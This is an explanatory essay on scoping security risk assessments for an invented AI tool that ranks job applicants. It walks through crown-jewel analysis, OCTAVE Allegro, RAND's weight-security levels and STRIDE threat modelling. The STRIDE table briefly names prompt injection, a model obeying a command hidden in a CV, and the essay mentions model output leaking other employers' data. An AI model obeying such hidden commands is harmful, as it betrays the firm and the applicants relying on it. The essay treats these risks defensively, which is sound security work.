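# Scoping cybersecurity risk assessments for AI systems built on learned models

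## What the scope of a security risk assessment is

A cybersecurity risk assessment is a structured attempt to work out what could go wrong with an organisation's computer systems and data, how likely each problem is, and how much damage it would do. Organisations carry one out before they decide where to spend money on protection, and repeat it as their systems change. No team can examine everything, so the assessors first set a scope, which is a written statement of what the assessment covers, what it leaves out and what it assumes. All later work stays within that scope, so if the payroll server is missing from it, nobody looks for the server's weaknesses, and a reader of the finished assessment will probably not notice the gap.

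Most scopes start from a list of the system's parts. This approach is sensible for much ordinary software, but it is much less clear whether it suits a system built around an AI model. Explaining why requires defining some terms first.

### The vocabulary of risk

An asset is anything whose loss, disclosure, alteration or unavailability would cause harm, such as a customer database, a booking service or a laptop. Burnap (2021), in *Risk Management & Governance*, part of the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, puts vulnerability, threat, likelihood and impact at the core of most assessment methods. A vulnerability is something open to attack or misuse, and a threat is a person, event or action capable of exploiting it. If a web form mishandles input so that a malicious string could delete tables from the database behind it, then in Burnap's usage the flaw in the form is the vulnerability and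 the hacker who types the string is the threat. Likelihood measures how possible it is that the threat will exploit the vulnerability. Impact is the resulting harm to the objectives the assessment is meant to protect. Vulnerabilities and threats don't have to be technical, so Burnap counts a shortage of staff as a vulnerability and a badly trained employee as a threat.

The UK government's method for its own digital services combines these terms in one sentence. In the October 2025 version of *Performing a security risk assessment*, Government Security Group asks teams to write each risk as a statement that identifies the threat actor, what the actor does, which vulnerability of which asset the actor exploits, and what follows. A statement might read, "There is a risk that a fraudster takes over the company's email account by guessing a weak password, resulting in customers receiving false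 invoices."

The team then scores the statement. It rates likelihood from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (almost certain) and impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (critical), then multiplies the two to get a severity out of 25. Government Security Group's example pairs a likelihood of 4 with an impact of 4, for a severity of 16, which counts as high. This arithmetic is crude, since an almost certain risk with minor impact (5 × 1) and an unlikely risk with critical impact (1 × 5) both score 5. Burnap also warns that researchers have found limitations in combining several measurements into one matrix. Still, the score gives a team a repeatable way to decide which risks to deal with first.

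Scope limits what can fill each part of that sentence. It determines which assets the team lists and therefore which vulnerabilities the team can find, because a vulnerability is usually defined as a weakness of something. ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, defines it in the standard ISO/IEC 27005 as a weakness of an asset or of a control, meaning a safeguard. Scope also narrows the threats, since an assessor who has left out the office building will not consider burglary, and it narrows the impacts to those that fall on the people and things it includes.

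### The example: a tool that ranks job applicants

The example throughout is an invented company, and its figures are illustrative. The firm has eight employees and sells 30 employers a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Another company, the supplier, runs the model on its own servers, and the firm pays to send it text and get text back over the internet. The firm has also fine-tuned the model, which means that it uploaded 20,000 past hiring decisions through the supplier's interface and the supplier's systems trained the model further on them. The adjusted model stays with the supplier. The firm can use, retrain or delete it, but cannot inspect its internals.

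When a CV arrives, the tool reads it, searches a store of past decisions for similar applicants, and sends the CV and the search results to the model along with the firm's instructions. The model returns a score, which the tool writes to the client's account. If the score is high enough, the tool also emails the applicant an invitation to interview, without anyone at the firm reading the CV first.

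The model makes this system different from the applicant-tracking software of twenty years ago. If that older software rejected everyone without a degree, a programmer had written a rule to do so, and another programmer could find the line and delete it. A learned model has no such line because its behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a training process has fitted to data. Training runs the model on an example, compares its output with the desired output, adjusts the weights to bring the output slightly closer, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A large language model can have many billions of weights. If the firm's past decisions favoured applicants from certain universities, fine-tuning may well have adjusted the weights so that the model favours the same applicants, even though nobody at the firm or the supplier wrote a rule to that effect.

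So data plays a different role here. In the older software, past hiring decisions were records in a database, and corrupting one damaged only that record. Once the firm trains a model on them, they help determine how the tool treats every future applicant. The prompt, the text the model receives each time someone uses it, also shapes behaviour. In the firm's tool, the prompt is a single stretch of text containing the instructions ("score this applicant from 0 to 100 against the job description"), the retrieved past decisions and the CV. Training data, weights and prompt jointly produce the score. The firm's programmers wrote only the ordinary code that moves text from one place to another and a small part of the prompt.

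### What a scope statement contains

Scoping is the first of six steps in the Government Security Group's method. The team outlines the users, data assets, system components and interconnections under assessment, and notes its assumptions and constraints. It then draws a diagram with a boundary showing what is in and out of scope. The team also agrees on terminology, a scoring method, and how long the results will be reliable enough for making decisions. The results need a time limit because attackers change their methods even when the service stays the same. If a project grows in stages, the team has to revisit the scope whenever data, users or components are added.

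Following those headings, the firm might produce a first draft like this one:

| Heading | First draft |
|---|---|
| Users | Recruiters at client employers; applicants; the firm's own staff |
| Data | CVs; past hiring decisions; scores; invitation emails |
| Components | Web application; store of past decisions; code that assembles the prompt; email account; fine-tuned model |
| Interconnections | CV uploads; searches of the store; calls to the supplier's interface; outgoing email |
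| Assumptions | The supplier secures its own servers and keeps the firm's training examples private |
| Constraints | The firm cannot inspect the weights |
| Out of scope | The supplier's servers and the original training of the model; clients' own recruitment systems |

The draft is reasonable, but the fine-tuned model is difficult to place. The draft lists it under "components" and the machines it runs on under "out of scope". Government Security Group's rule of thumb is that the boundary normally goes where the team has influence over the security controls. By that rule, the model belongs mostly outside the scope, because the supplier decides who can access the weights and when to patch the servers, even though the firm chose the training examples and writes the instructions.

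Made Tech's *Threat Management Guidance*, a consultancy's handbook that draws on advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a different rule. It tells teams to include elements that may be outside their direct control but still form part of their wider risk concerns. Under this rule, a model that decides who gets an interview is in scope, because it is plainly one of the firm's risk concerns. On paper, a team can easily reconcile the two rules by showing an outside element in the diagram and recording what the firm expects of it as an assumption. But writing down an assumption is much easier than checking it, and a small company is likely to list the parts of a system it understands least as assumptions.

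US federal practice defines the boundary more formally. Under the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a senior official must accept the risk of running an information system before it goes into operation. The authorization boundary shows what that acceptance covers. NIST's glossary entry *system boundary* defines it as all the components of the system to be authorized, excluding connected systems that have their own authorization. The more general term "system boundary" refers to the line between the parts an assessment examines and the parts it treats as surroundings.

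SP 800-37 gives organisations considerable freedom in where they draw the authorization boundary. The elements inside it, which include people and processes as well as technology, generally fall under the same direct management, meaning that one organisation has budgetary, programmatic or operational authority over them. It also helps if they support the same mission, handle similar information or run in the same environment. A boundary that is too wide makes the assessment needlessly complicated, while one that is too narrow leaves the organisation with many small systems to manage separately, at greater cost.

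The management test excludes the supplier's servers from the firm's authorization boundary, but the risk from them remains. NIST holds organisations accountable for the risk they incur by using outside products and services, and expects them to consider the risks that connections across the boundary bring in. An authorization boundary is therefore useful for establishing who is responsible for what, but harm can also originate outside it.

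### Starting from the parts or from the whole

Once a team has agreed on a boundary, it still has to choose how to assess what lies inside it. Until some years ago, British government projects had a standard method, Information Assurance Standard No. 1, which consultants used to assess risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system. According to Mackay, a security consultant writing for BCS, the chartered institute for IT, the NCSC stopped supporting the standard because people were justifying decisions by pointing to an accreditation or a protective marking without understanding much about the underlying technical risk. The NCSC instead endorsed two approaches, which organisations could choose between or combine.

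Component-driven assessment works from the bottom up. For each part, the team asks what threatens it, how vulnerable it is and how much harm its compromise would do, then deals with the worst risks first. At the firm, someone would check whether the email account has a weak password, who can read the store of past decisions, and whether the web application mishandles uploaded files. Someone is responsible for each of these issues, and most have a known remedy.

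System-driven assessment works from the top down. It starts with the system's purpose and what the system must not do, then examines how the parts interact to cause or prevent those outcomes. The firm would start with something like "the tool must never show one employer's applicants to another" and trace how that could happen, including cases where every part works as its designers intended.

Burnap reproduces the NCSC's summary of when to use each approach. Component-driven methods suit analysing individual technical parts, and less complex systems where people understand the connections well and have already agreed on what the system physically does. System-driven methods suit breaches that emerge from the interaction of many parts, or that nobody can trace to a single point of failure. They also help a team set security requirements before the design exists, or bring together safety,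 legal and security staff who disagree about what the system is for.

The top-down approach takes more work, since someone has to work out all the dependencies, and Burnap considers it necessary only where there is real complexity. For a simple office network, the bottom-up, component-driven approach may be better. One assessment can also use both, which Burnap shows with a hierarchy borrowed from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. It puts goals and forbidden failure states at the top and hardware, software, data and staff lower down. The NCSC also wants organisations to use both approaches. In practice, though, a beginner, such as an eight-person firm with no security specialist, will probably meet the bottom-up version first. JD Supra's *UK NCSC revises risk management guidance* reports that the NCSC revised its guidance in June 2023, for the first time since 2018. The revision added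 a basic method for newcomers, which UKAuthority's *NCSC updates cyber risk management guidance* describes as similar to the component-driven approach and unsuitable for complex scenarios.

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27005 draws a similar distinction between two starting points for identifying risks. The fullest public summary is *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, from the training company PECB. It describes an asset-based approach, which starts from a detailed list of assets, threats and vulnerabilities and builds "operational scenarios" that help a team judge likelihood and choose specific remedies. The event-based approach starts at a higher level, with the sources of risk, their aims and whom they would affect, and produces "strategic scenarios" that help a team judge how severe the consequences would be. The 2018 edition divided risk identification into set activities, beginning with the identification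 of assets. PECB notes that the 2022 edition no longer specifies those activities, so organisations following it have more freedom to start from something other than an asset inventory.

Some practitioners think the choice between asset-based and scenario-based assessment hardly matters. According to O'Reilly's *Scenario-Based Risk Assessment*, the British standard BS 7799-3 treats the two as fundamentally identical. In asset terms, an event is a threat exploiting a vulnerability, and its consequence is the asset plus the nature of the compromise. A team should therefore arrive at the same risk with either approach.

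That argument is sound as long as the team can describe every bad outcome as a compromise of a particular asset. Government Security Group builds the same expectation into its sample risk register. In the sample entry, a criminal uploads a document containing malicious code to a grants system, and the component at risk is listed as "application server". This is a good answer because an engineer can act on the application server.

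Suppose that the firm's tool has been scoring qualified applicants from one region ten points too low (an illustrative figure). Nobody has broken into the store, the email account works, and the supplier's servers are running normally. Writing "fine-tuned model" in the component field would be right in a sense, but nobody could tell from that entry whether to examine the past decisions, the retrieved examples, the wording of the instructions, the supplier's original training, or some combination of them. In its table, the NCSC assigns component-driven methods to systems whose connections people understand well. The tool looks about as simple as an office network on a diagram, but probably nobody understands the connection between 20,000 hiring decisions and a score that well. What must be true of a system for a list of its components to be an adequate scope?

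## Asset inventories and crown-jewel lists

Once an organisation has listed its assets, it must decide which to examine first. Security specialists call these the crown jewels, meaning the few assets whose compromise would stop the organisation from meeting its main objectives. Two well-documented methods, Crown Jewels Analysis and OCTAVE Allegro, cover both how to list assets and how to choose among them. Each relies on a definition of an asset, and those definitions largely show what must be true of a system before a list of its components can serve as the scope of an assessment.

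### Crown Jewels Analysis

MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, developed Crown Jewels Analysis and has used it on Air Force, Navy and missile-defence projects. According to MITRE's *Crown Jewels Analysis*, a capable attacker may stay inside a network for a long time, and no one can afford to design every machine to keep working under attack, so an organisation has to identify the machines that must keep working.

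Crown jewels analysis starts with an organisation's purposes and works down to its equipment. *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) describes four layers. The top layer is mission objectives, such as providing uninterrupted power to critical systems. These depend on operational tasks, such as collecting readings to monitor a process. The tasks depend on system functions, such as polling devices for data, and the functions depend on assets, which include servers, workstations, controllers and network equipment. *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA)* (Fitzpatrick, 2021), a set of slides for hospitals, gives typical sizes of three to six objectives and 40 to 200 assets. Senior managers supply the information for the upper layers, and IT staff and operators supply it for the lower ones. The analysts need both groups because often nobody in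 an organisation understands all of its dependencies (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022).

The analysts then put numbers on the links. Managers compare the objectives two at a time, and the analysts turn the comparisons into weights that add up to one. In Fitzpatrick's sample hospital, delivering healthcare gets 0.348 and staying cost-effective gets 0.174. For each link further down, experts judge what would happen to the upper item if the lower one failed or did not work as intended. The default scores are:

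- 95 if the upper item becomes unachievable
- 70 if it is degraded even with a workaround
- 30 if people can still achieve it through a documented workaround
- 0 if nothing changes

A weighted average of these scores gives each item a relative weight, which the analysts carry down to the layer below.

Finally, software simulates the failure of each asset in turn and traces the effects up through the layers. An asset whose failure makes a major objective fail is a crown jewel. This step is separate from the weighting because a rarely used machine can have a low relative weight and still cause an objective to fail when it breaks. For cases such as crewed spaceflight, where lives depend on the outcome, Fitzpatrick's version also has a stricter setting that treats every degraded result as a failure.

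### OCTAVE Allegro

OCTAVE Allegro, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from information. In earlier versions of OCTAVE, a team could begin with people, systems, software or hardware, and *Introducing OCTAVE Allegro* (Caralli, Stevens and colleagues, 2007) reports that some users ended up with assets too broad or too narrow to assess. In Allegro, the team chooses an information asset, such as a customer database, and treats everything else only as a "container", meaning anything that stores, transports or processes that information. A container can be a server, a filing cabinet or a person. One example in the paper is an employee who alone knows how to make a product and is talking about leaving.

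The team first agrees on what counts as a low, medium or high impact on the organisation. It then writes a profile of the asset, recording what it includes, why it is critical, who owns it and how much confidentiality, integrity and availability it needs. The owner sets those requirements, and the custodians, who run the containers that hold the information, have to meet them. Next the team maps every container, inside and outside the organisation, and works out what could go wrong in each. The information inherits any weakness of its containers. If a company rents servers from a supplier that rents storage from another firm, a flaw in that storage puts the company's information at risk, even if the company has never heard of the storage firm.

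A small company can manage this work. Caralli and colleagues have seen teams of one to seven people do it after about a day and a half of training, though a first assessment of a single asset can take several days. They also warn that the result goes out of date when the asset's surroundings change.

The firm in the running example could choose its 20,000 past hiring decisions as an information asset. The containers would include the store that the tool searches, the employee who prepared the training file, the laptop they used, and the supplier's servers. The fine-tuned model also counts as a container, because training processed the decisions and the weights may retain traces of them. The firm can correct or delete a record in the store, but it can't look up one applicant's data in the weights, let alone remove it.

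### What the methods take for granted

Both methods need assets that people can tell apart. Kertzner and colleagues use a US Department of Defense directive's definition of an asset as "a distinguishable entity that provides a service or capability". Caralli and colleagues also want each asset's boundaries defined unambiguously. Each asset also needs an owner, or at least someone who can say what it is for and what would count as damage to it. Finally, the team must be able to trace the effects of an asset's failure through known dependencies, from a failed server to a lost function to a missed objective.

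A payroll database meets all of these conditions. It is a separate system, the finance department owns it, and if it goes down, employees don't get paid.

The fine-tuned model meets part of the definition of an information asset. It is a distinguishable set of files on the supplier's servers, the firm can act as its owner with the supplier as custodian, and the tool stops if the files are lost. Integrity is harder to apply. Caralli and colleagues define it as an information asset remaining in the condition its owner intended. The owner of a database can usually describe that condition, and a technician can compare the current copy with a good backup. The supplier could make the same comparison for the model's weights and find every number unchanged since training, while the model still marks down good applicants as it did on its first day. The firm intended certain behaviour rather than a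 particular set of weights, and it can look for that behaviour only in the scores.

### Ranking the example firm's assets

Suppose the firm has three objectives: to rank applicants correctly, to keep CVs confidential, and to keep the tool available. The numbers here are illustrative. The founders judge correct ranking twice as important as confidentiality and four times as important as availability, and confidentiality twice as important as availability. Adding up each objective's ratios, including 1 for itself, gives 7 for correct ranking (1 + 2 + 4), 3.5 for confidentiality (½ + 1 + 2), and 1.75 for availability (¼ + ½ + 1). Dividing each total by their sum, 12.25, gives weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

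A full analysis would work down through tasks and functions. Because its draft scope has only five components, the firm can skip these steps and score each component directly against the objectives, using MITRE's default values.

| Asset | Correct ranking (0.57) | Confidential CVs (0.29) | Availability (0.14) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Code that assembles the prompt | 95 | 70 | 95 | 88 |
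| Store of past decisions | 70 | 95 | 0 | 67 |
| Web application | 30 | 95 | 95 | 58 |
| Email account | 0 | 70 | 0 | 20 |

The model gets 95 for correct ranking because it produces the scores, and 95 for availability because the firm has no documented substitute. It also affects confidentiality, though less obviously, because it reads every CV along with records of similar past applicants. If it returned some of that text instead of a score, the tool could write one employer's applicant data into another employer's account, and the firm could not undo the disclosure.

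The table has some use, because it would draw the founders' attention to the prompt-assembly code, which they might otherwise have treated as routine infrastructure. But four of the five assets have at least one 95, which makes all four crown jewels by MITRE's definition. Kertzner and colleagues recommend the analysis for places with too many devices to assess one by one, and a firm with five components can assess each of them.

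The top row is the most disappointing because the founders learn from it only that they should protect the model, which they probably knew. Its three identical scores represent three different problems. To guard against bad rankings, the firm might test the model on applicants whose merits it already knows. To guard against disclosure, it might add a line of ordinary code that rejects any output except a number from 0 to 100. To guard against an outage, it might arrange a second supplier. None of these measures follows from the instruction to protect the model, and the last two don't involve any work on the model itself.

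MITRE could fairly reply that the ranking was never meant to settle such questions, because the crown jewels then go through a separate threat assessment and security staff audit them before other assets. Auditing works well for a server, because an auditor can check its software version, settings and user list, but a model's weights contain nothing comparable to check.

The firm could also make its objectives more precise, for instance by adding "score applicants from every region by the same standard". This is worth doing because it gives the firm something to test, but it doesn't improve the inventory. The new objective depends on the same model as the old one, and nobody can divide the weights into one asset that handles region and another that handles everything else. The team will also miss the ten-point regional bias described earlier if it simulates failure only as something stopping,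 since every function still runs and every applicant still gets a score. MITRE's wording does cover an asset that fails to perform as intended, but someone has to have written down what was intended, and the four layers have no place for that below the objectives.

### Where the method fits: theft of weights

A crown-jewel list works very well for one AI risk, the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines how developers of the most capable models could prevent this theft, and describes the weights as the crown jewels of such a company's work.

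RAND chose the weights partly because they are valuable. They are the product of all the computing power, data and technique that went into training, and RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid those training costs and could run the stolen model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) by RAND's estimate.

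Weights are also easier to guard than the alternatives. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them out of a building takes time and leaves traces. Most staff need to use the model but not to read the files, so the developer can give them a restricted interface. By contrast, an engineer can memorize the model's architecture, and many engineers need to know it.

From the literature and interviews with 32 experts, RAND assembled 38 ways of stealing weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should withstand:

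| Level | Attackers the system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Many of the measures follow from treating the weights as a single valuable object. At SL2, the developer gathers all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems. At SL3, the developer reduces the number of people with access and hardens the interfaces they use to work with the model.

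Theft of model weights meets every condition that an inventory relies on. The weights are in separate files, the developer owns them, and the harm follows from one event, a copy leaving the developer's control. Protecting the files doesn't require knowing what any individual weight does. RAND achieved this clarity by explicitly narrowing its scope. It excluded the poisoning of training data and most attacks through the text that a model reads, and it set aside the model's integrity and availability while acknowledging that they matter. Those exclusions cover most of what could go wrong for the example firm.

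The method works less well for assets that are hard to delimit, even when they belong to the same companies and may attract the same thieves. In a second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that make models better. Weights can sit on secured servers as discrete files, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and it can leak in a conversation. They conclude that a developer might not be able to rely on protecting "just a few crown jewels", and recommend dividing up the knowledge so that few people hold all of it.

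### What developers promise in 2026

Large developers now commonly promise to protect model weights. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found measures for this in 11 of the 12 safety policies that developers had published by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), commits signatories to protect adequately against model theft and to name the attackers they mean to keep out. RAND also defines its security levels by the attackers each is meant to keep out.

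It is harder to find out whether developers keep the promise. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* critically reviewed the claims that four developers made in 2025. It found that Anthropic said it could resist organised criminals, but its standard excluded any insider with access to systems that process the weights. This is a large exception because SL3 is partly meant to protect against insiders, and an outsider who hacks an employee's account can act as one. The review also found that Google DeepMind claimed only SL2, OpenAI said almost nothing specific, and xAI gave no support for its claim to be safe from thieves who lack state backing. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve developers' policies and judged many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had met them.

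Several developers have since rewritten their policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks but says the frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The index judges the frameworks as a whole, so weight security may be better or worse than the rest, but customers still have to take much of it on trust.

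The example firm is such a customer. It doesn't hold its model's weights, so it can't centralise the copies or restrict the supplier's staff. Protecting the weights is the part of AI security where crown-jewel thinking works best, and here it is mostly the supplier's job. In Allegro's terms, the supplier's servers are an external container whose weaknesses the firm inherits. The firm can ask the supplier which attackers it defends against and record the answer as an assumption in its scope.

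### Assets that nobody ranked

The standard criticism of crown-jewel lists is that an intruder can enter through something nobody thought worth ranking and then move towards their target. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorised people used an outside contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model the company was releasing to a limited group that same day. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights, and Anthropic may well have accounted for contractors in its plans, but the contractor's access was valuable only because it led to the model.

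MITRE answers that mapping dependencies should reveal such things, including links too subtle for less rigorous methods to find. Fitzpatrick adds that the map contains every task, function and asset, whether or not anyone initially thought it critical. This answer is good but limited. The example firm's draft scope omits the secret key that its software sends to the supplier with each request. Anyone who traced the function "send the prompt to the model" down to its assets would find the key quickly, because the tool stops working without it. They might then realise that someone who stole the key could also retrain or delete the model.

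A dependency map records what the organisation needs, but an attacker can also use things it doesn't need. For example, the training file left on an employee's laptop holds 20,000 hiring decisions. No objective depends on the file, so no line on the map leads to it, and the simulation would show that losing the laptop does no harm. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes extra, less secure copies of sensitive data for much the same reason. Allegro does better here because the team asks where the information is, whether or not anyone still uses it there. A small firm with time for only one method should probably choose Allegro, but start with objectives as MITRE does.

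Neither method would draw much attention to an individual CV, because losing one harms only one applicant and its score would be close to zero. But a stranger wrote the CV, and the model will read it alongside the firm's own instructions. Allegro's worksheets would list the places that hold or process the CV, but not the route it takes between them or what it comes into contact with along the way.

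## Data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries

A team can trace the route a CV takes by drawing a data-flow diagram, which shows external parties, processes, data stores and the data that flows between them. Security teams use these diagrams for threat modelling, or reviewing a system's design for ways to attack it. A team can use a checklist called STRIDE to turn the diagram into a fixed number of questions, so it knows when it has finished.

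### The elements of a diagram

Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, set out the version that Microsoft developed for its own software. It has four kinds of element:

- External entities are people or outside systems that send data in or receive it, drawn as rectangles.
- Processes are running programs, drawn as circles.
- Data stores are files and databases, drawn as two parallel lines.
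- Data flows are arrows that show data moving from one element to another.

Microsoft added a fifth symbol, the trust boundary, a dotted line drawn where data passes between parts with different privileges or owners. A program that receives data across such a line shouldn't assume the sender is honest. Hernan and colleagues admit that placing these lines is subjective, because trust depends on the purpose. The example firm might trust its supplier to run a model but not to keep applicants' CVs.

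A few rules help in checking a data-flow diagram. Every data store needs something that writes to it and something that reads from it. Data can't move from a person to a data store by itself, so the diagram needs a process between them. Similar elements inside one trust boundary can usually share a symbol, which keeps the diagram readable.

### From the diagram to a list of questions

STRIDE is an acronym for six types of threat. In the STRIDE-per-element variant, the analyst takes each element in turn and considers only the threats that apply to that kind of element.

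| Threat | Meaning | External entity | Process | Data store | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Tampering | Changing something without permission | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Repudiation | Denying having done something | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Information disclosure | Seeing something without permission | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Denial of service | Stopping or degrading a service | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
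| Elevation of privilege | Gaining abilities one should not have | | ✓ | | |
| Questions per element | | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The analyst doesn't ask about spoofing or elevation of privilege for an arrow in the diagram, because a data flow has no identity to steal and no privileges to raise.

Each tick marks a very general threat, so Microsoft's method includes threat trees, which break the threat into specific ways of carrying it out. Hernan and colleagues use the example of a system that collects sales figures from a company's sales force. On their first pass over the diagram, they noted that someone might alter the figures in transit. They then used the tree for tampering with a data flow, which led them to ask whether the system would notice a valid message arriving twice. If it wouldn't, a salesperson competing for a holiday could submit the same sales again.

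Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) describes the list of potential threats as "automatically determined" once the diagram exists. This helps people who don't do security for a living. According to Microsoft's *stride chart* (2007), the company used to ask its developers to brainstorm threats and found that they did much better with some structure. But the list includes many pointless entries. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats for one tiny component, but says that many or most of them don't matter.

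### The example firm's diagram

A first data-flow diagram of the firm's tool has two external entities, the applicant and the recruiter. It has four processes: the web application, the code that assembles the prompt, the fine-tuned model and the email account. The data stores are the past decisions and the clients' accounts. As before, the details and counts are illustrative.

The applicant sends a CV to the web application. The recruiter sends the web application a job description and gets back a ranked list. The web application saves the job description in the client's account, reads job descriptions and scores from that account, and passes each CV with its job description to the prompt-assembly code. These are the first six flows. The prompt-assembly code searches the past decisions and receives similar cases, sends the prompt to the model and receives a score, and writes the score to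 the client's account. If the score is high enough, the code also sends the email account a request to invite the applicant. The email account then sends the invitation, which is the thirteenth flow.

This diagram breaks one of Hernan and colleagues' rules because it shows the tool reading the past decisions but shows nothing writing them. It omits the employee of the firm who loads the decisions through the web application. Correcting this adds one external entity and two flows.

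| Kind of element | Number | Questions each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entities | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Processes | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Data stores | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Data flows | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| All elements | 24 | | 81 |

The firm then draws one trust boundary around its own systems and another around the supplier's. Seven of the 15 flows cross a boundary. Five of these run between the firm's systems and people, and two run between the prompt-assembly code and the model. Hernan and colleagues would spend more effort on these seven than on the eight internal flows, but wouldn't ignore the internal ones, since someone might later move a database to another machine.

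Eight people can manage eighty-one questions, many of which need only a one-line answer. But answering them all wouldn't prove that the tool is secure. Hernan and colleagues concede that nobody can yet show that components which individually resist spoofing will still resist it together, and that threats often appear only once the components are combined.

### The model as one more process

The model appears on the diagram as a circle, like any other process, so the analyst asks the same six questions about it as about the web application.

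| Threat | Web application | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A fake site collects CVs | A fake server returns scores |
| Tampering | An intruder changes the code | An intruder retrains the model with a stolen key |
| Repudiation | No log shows who changed a job description | No log shows which prompt produced a score |
| Information disclosure | A page displays another employer's applicants | An answer repeats text from another employer's records |
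| Denial of service | A flood of uploads stops the site | An outage at the supplier stops the scoring |
| Elevation of privilege | A recruiter gains an administrator's rights | The model obeys a command hidden in a CV (prompt injection) |

These are good questions, and a firm that had never thought about the right-hand column would learn from it. But the ten-point bias against one region doesn't fit in any row. Each STRIDE threat involves someone doing what they shouldn't be able to do, whereas the firm's employee had full permission to load the past decisions and nobody changed them afterwards. Microsoft designed the checklist for attacks, so it would be unfair to call this omission a defect, but a team that scopes its assessment with these 81 questions alone will miss the bias.

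The diagram also omits the model's training. The rule about readers and writers exposed the missing employee because the past decisions are a data store. It doesn't expose the missing training because the model is drawn as a process, and the rule doesn't require a process to have a writer. The firm could fix this by drawing the weights as a data store that the model reads, then adding the training file, the supplier's training service and the three flows that connect them. The two stores, one process and three flows add at least 21 questions (6 + 6 + 9), for a total of 102. Several are valuable, such as whether someone could alter the training file before the employee uploads it. An analyst would need to know how models acquire their behaviour to think of drawing any of these elements.

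Hernan and colleagues recommend treating anything on the far side of a trust boundary as an external entity, because the team can't control what happens there. The model runs on the supplier's servers, so the firm could also reasonably draw it as a rectangle. This would reduce the questions about the model from six to two, removing tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Some of these would come up again at the two flows to and from the model, but elevation of privilege, whose row contains the hidden command, wouldn't.

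### Drawing the line around a system

Assessors don't ask about what a data-flow diagram leaves out. Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr (2006) warned in *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* that people draw these diagrams informally and review them by hand, so the diagrams may omit some of the program's entry points. The firm's diagram, like its draft scope, omits the leftover training file and the secret key.

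A diagram can help a team set its system boundary. The *Stage 2* guidance for GovAssure, the UK government's scheme for checking the security of its organisations' critical systems, tells organisations to establish where a system's data is stored, where it flows, which other systems it relies on and which dependencies are critical. They must document every application that stores or processes the data, and the guidance suggests that existing data-flow diagrams may help. The boundary diagram should cover the critical components, the less critical ones that share their boundary, and the points where data enters and leaves.

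Following the data quickly leads beyond the firm's own machines. The supplier's servers process every CV, so the firm would have to document them even though its draft scope leaves them out. The same reasoning could bring in the email service, the clients' recruitment systems and much of the internet. Under the UK Government's GovAssure guidance, organisations should limit the scope, but they have to state exactly what they exclude, justify the decision and consider the effect on other systems that share the excluded part. This is probably the most useful requirement for a small firm to adopt, because a written exclusion is much easier to challenge than an omission from the diagram.

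### How many threats people find

Hernan and colleagues report that nearly every Microsoft team that tried the method found a design issue it had overlooked, but they give no figures. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured the method's performance in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015). Over three years, they had 57 final-year master's students analyse a system for publishing digital newspapers. The students worked in teams of three to five, with about 50 pages of documentation, a four-hour lab session and some ten days to finish at home. Experts then counted the threats each team had identified correctly, identified incorrectly or overlooked.

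In the first two years, the average team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and overlooked 39. It found 1.8 correct threats per hour, excluding the time spent writing them up. One team overlooked 2 threats, while another overlooked 52. Teams that worked longer didn't find more. The students considered the method fairly easy and seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) tested whether it helps to look at the connections between elements. They had 110 master's students, in 27 teams, analyze a remote home-monitoring system. About half the teams used STRIDE per element. The others used STRIDE per interaction, in which the analyst considers two elements together with the flow between them, such as a sensor sending readings to a gateway. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two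 STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students, who worked mostly in pairs and had about half as much time.

| Experiment | Group | Reported threats that were correct | Existing threats that teams found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues | First two years | 81% | 36% |
| Scandariato and colleagues | Third year | 76% | 31% |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Per element | about 60% | 62% |
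| Tuma and Scandariato | Per interaction | about 60% | 49% |
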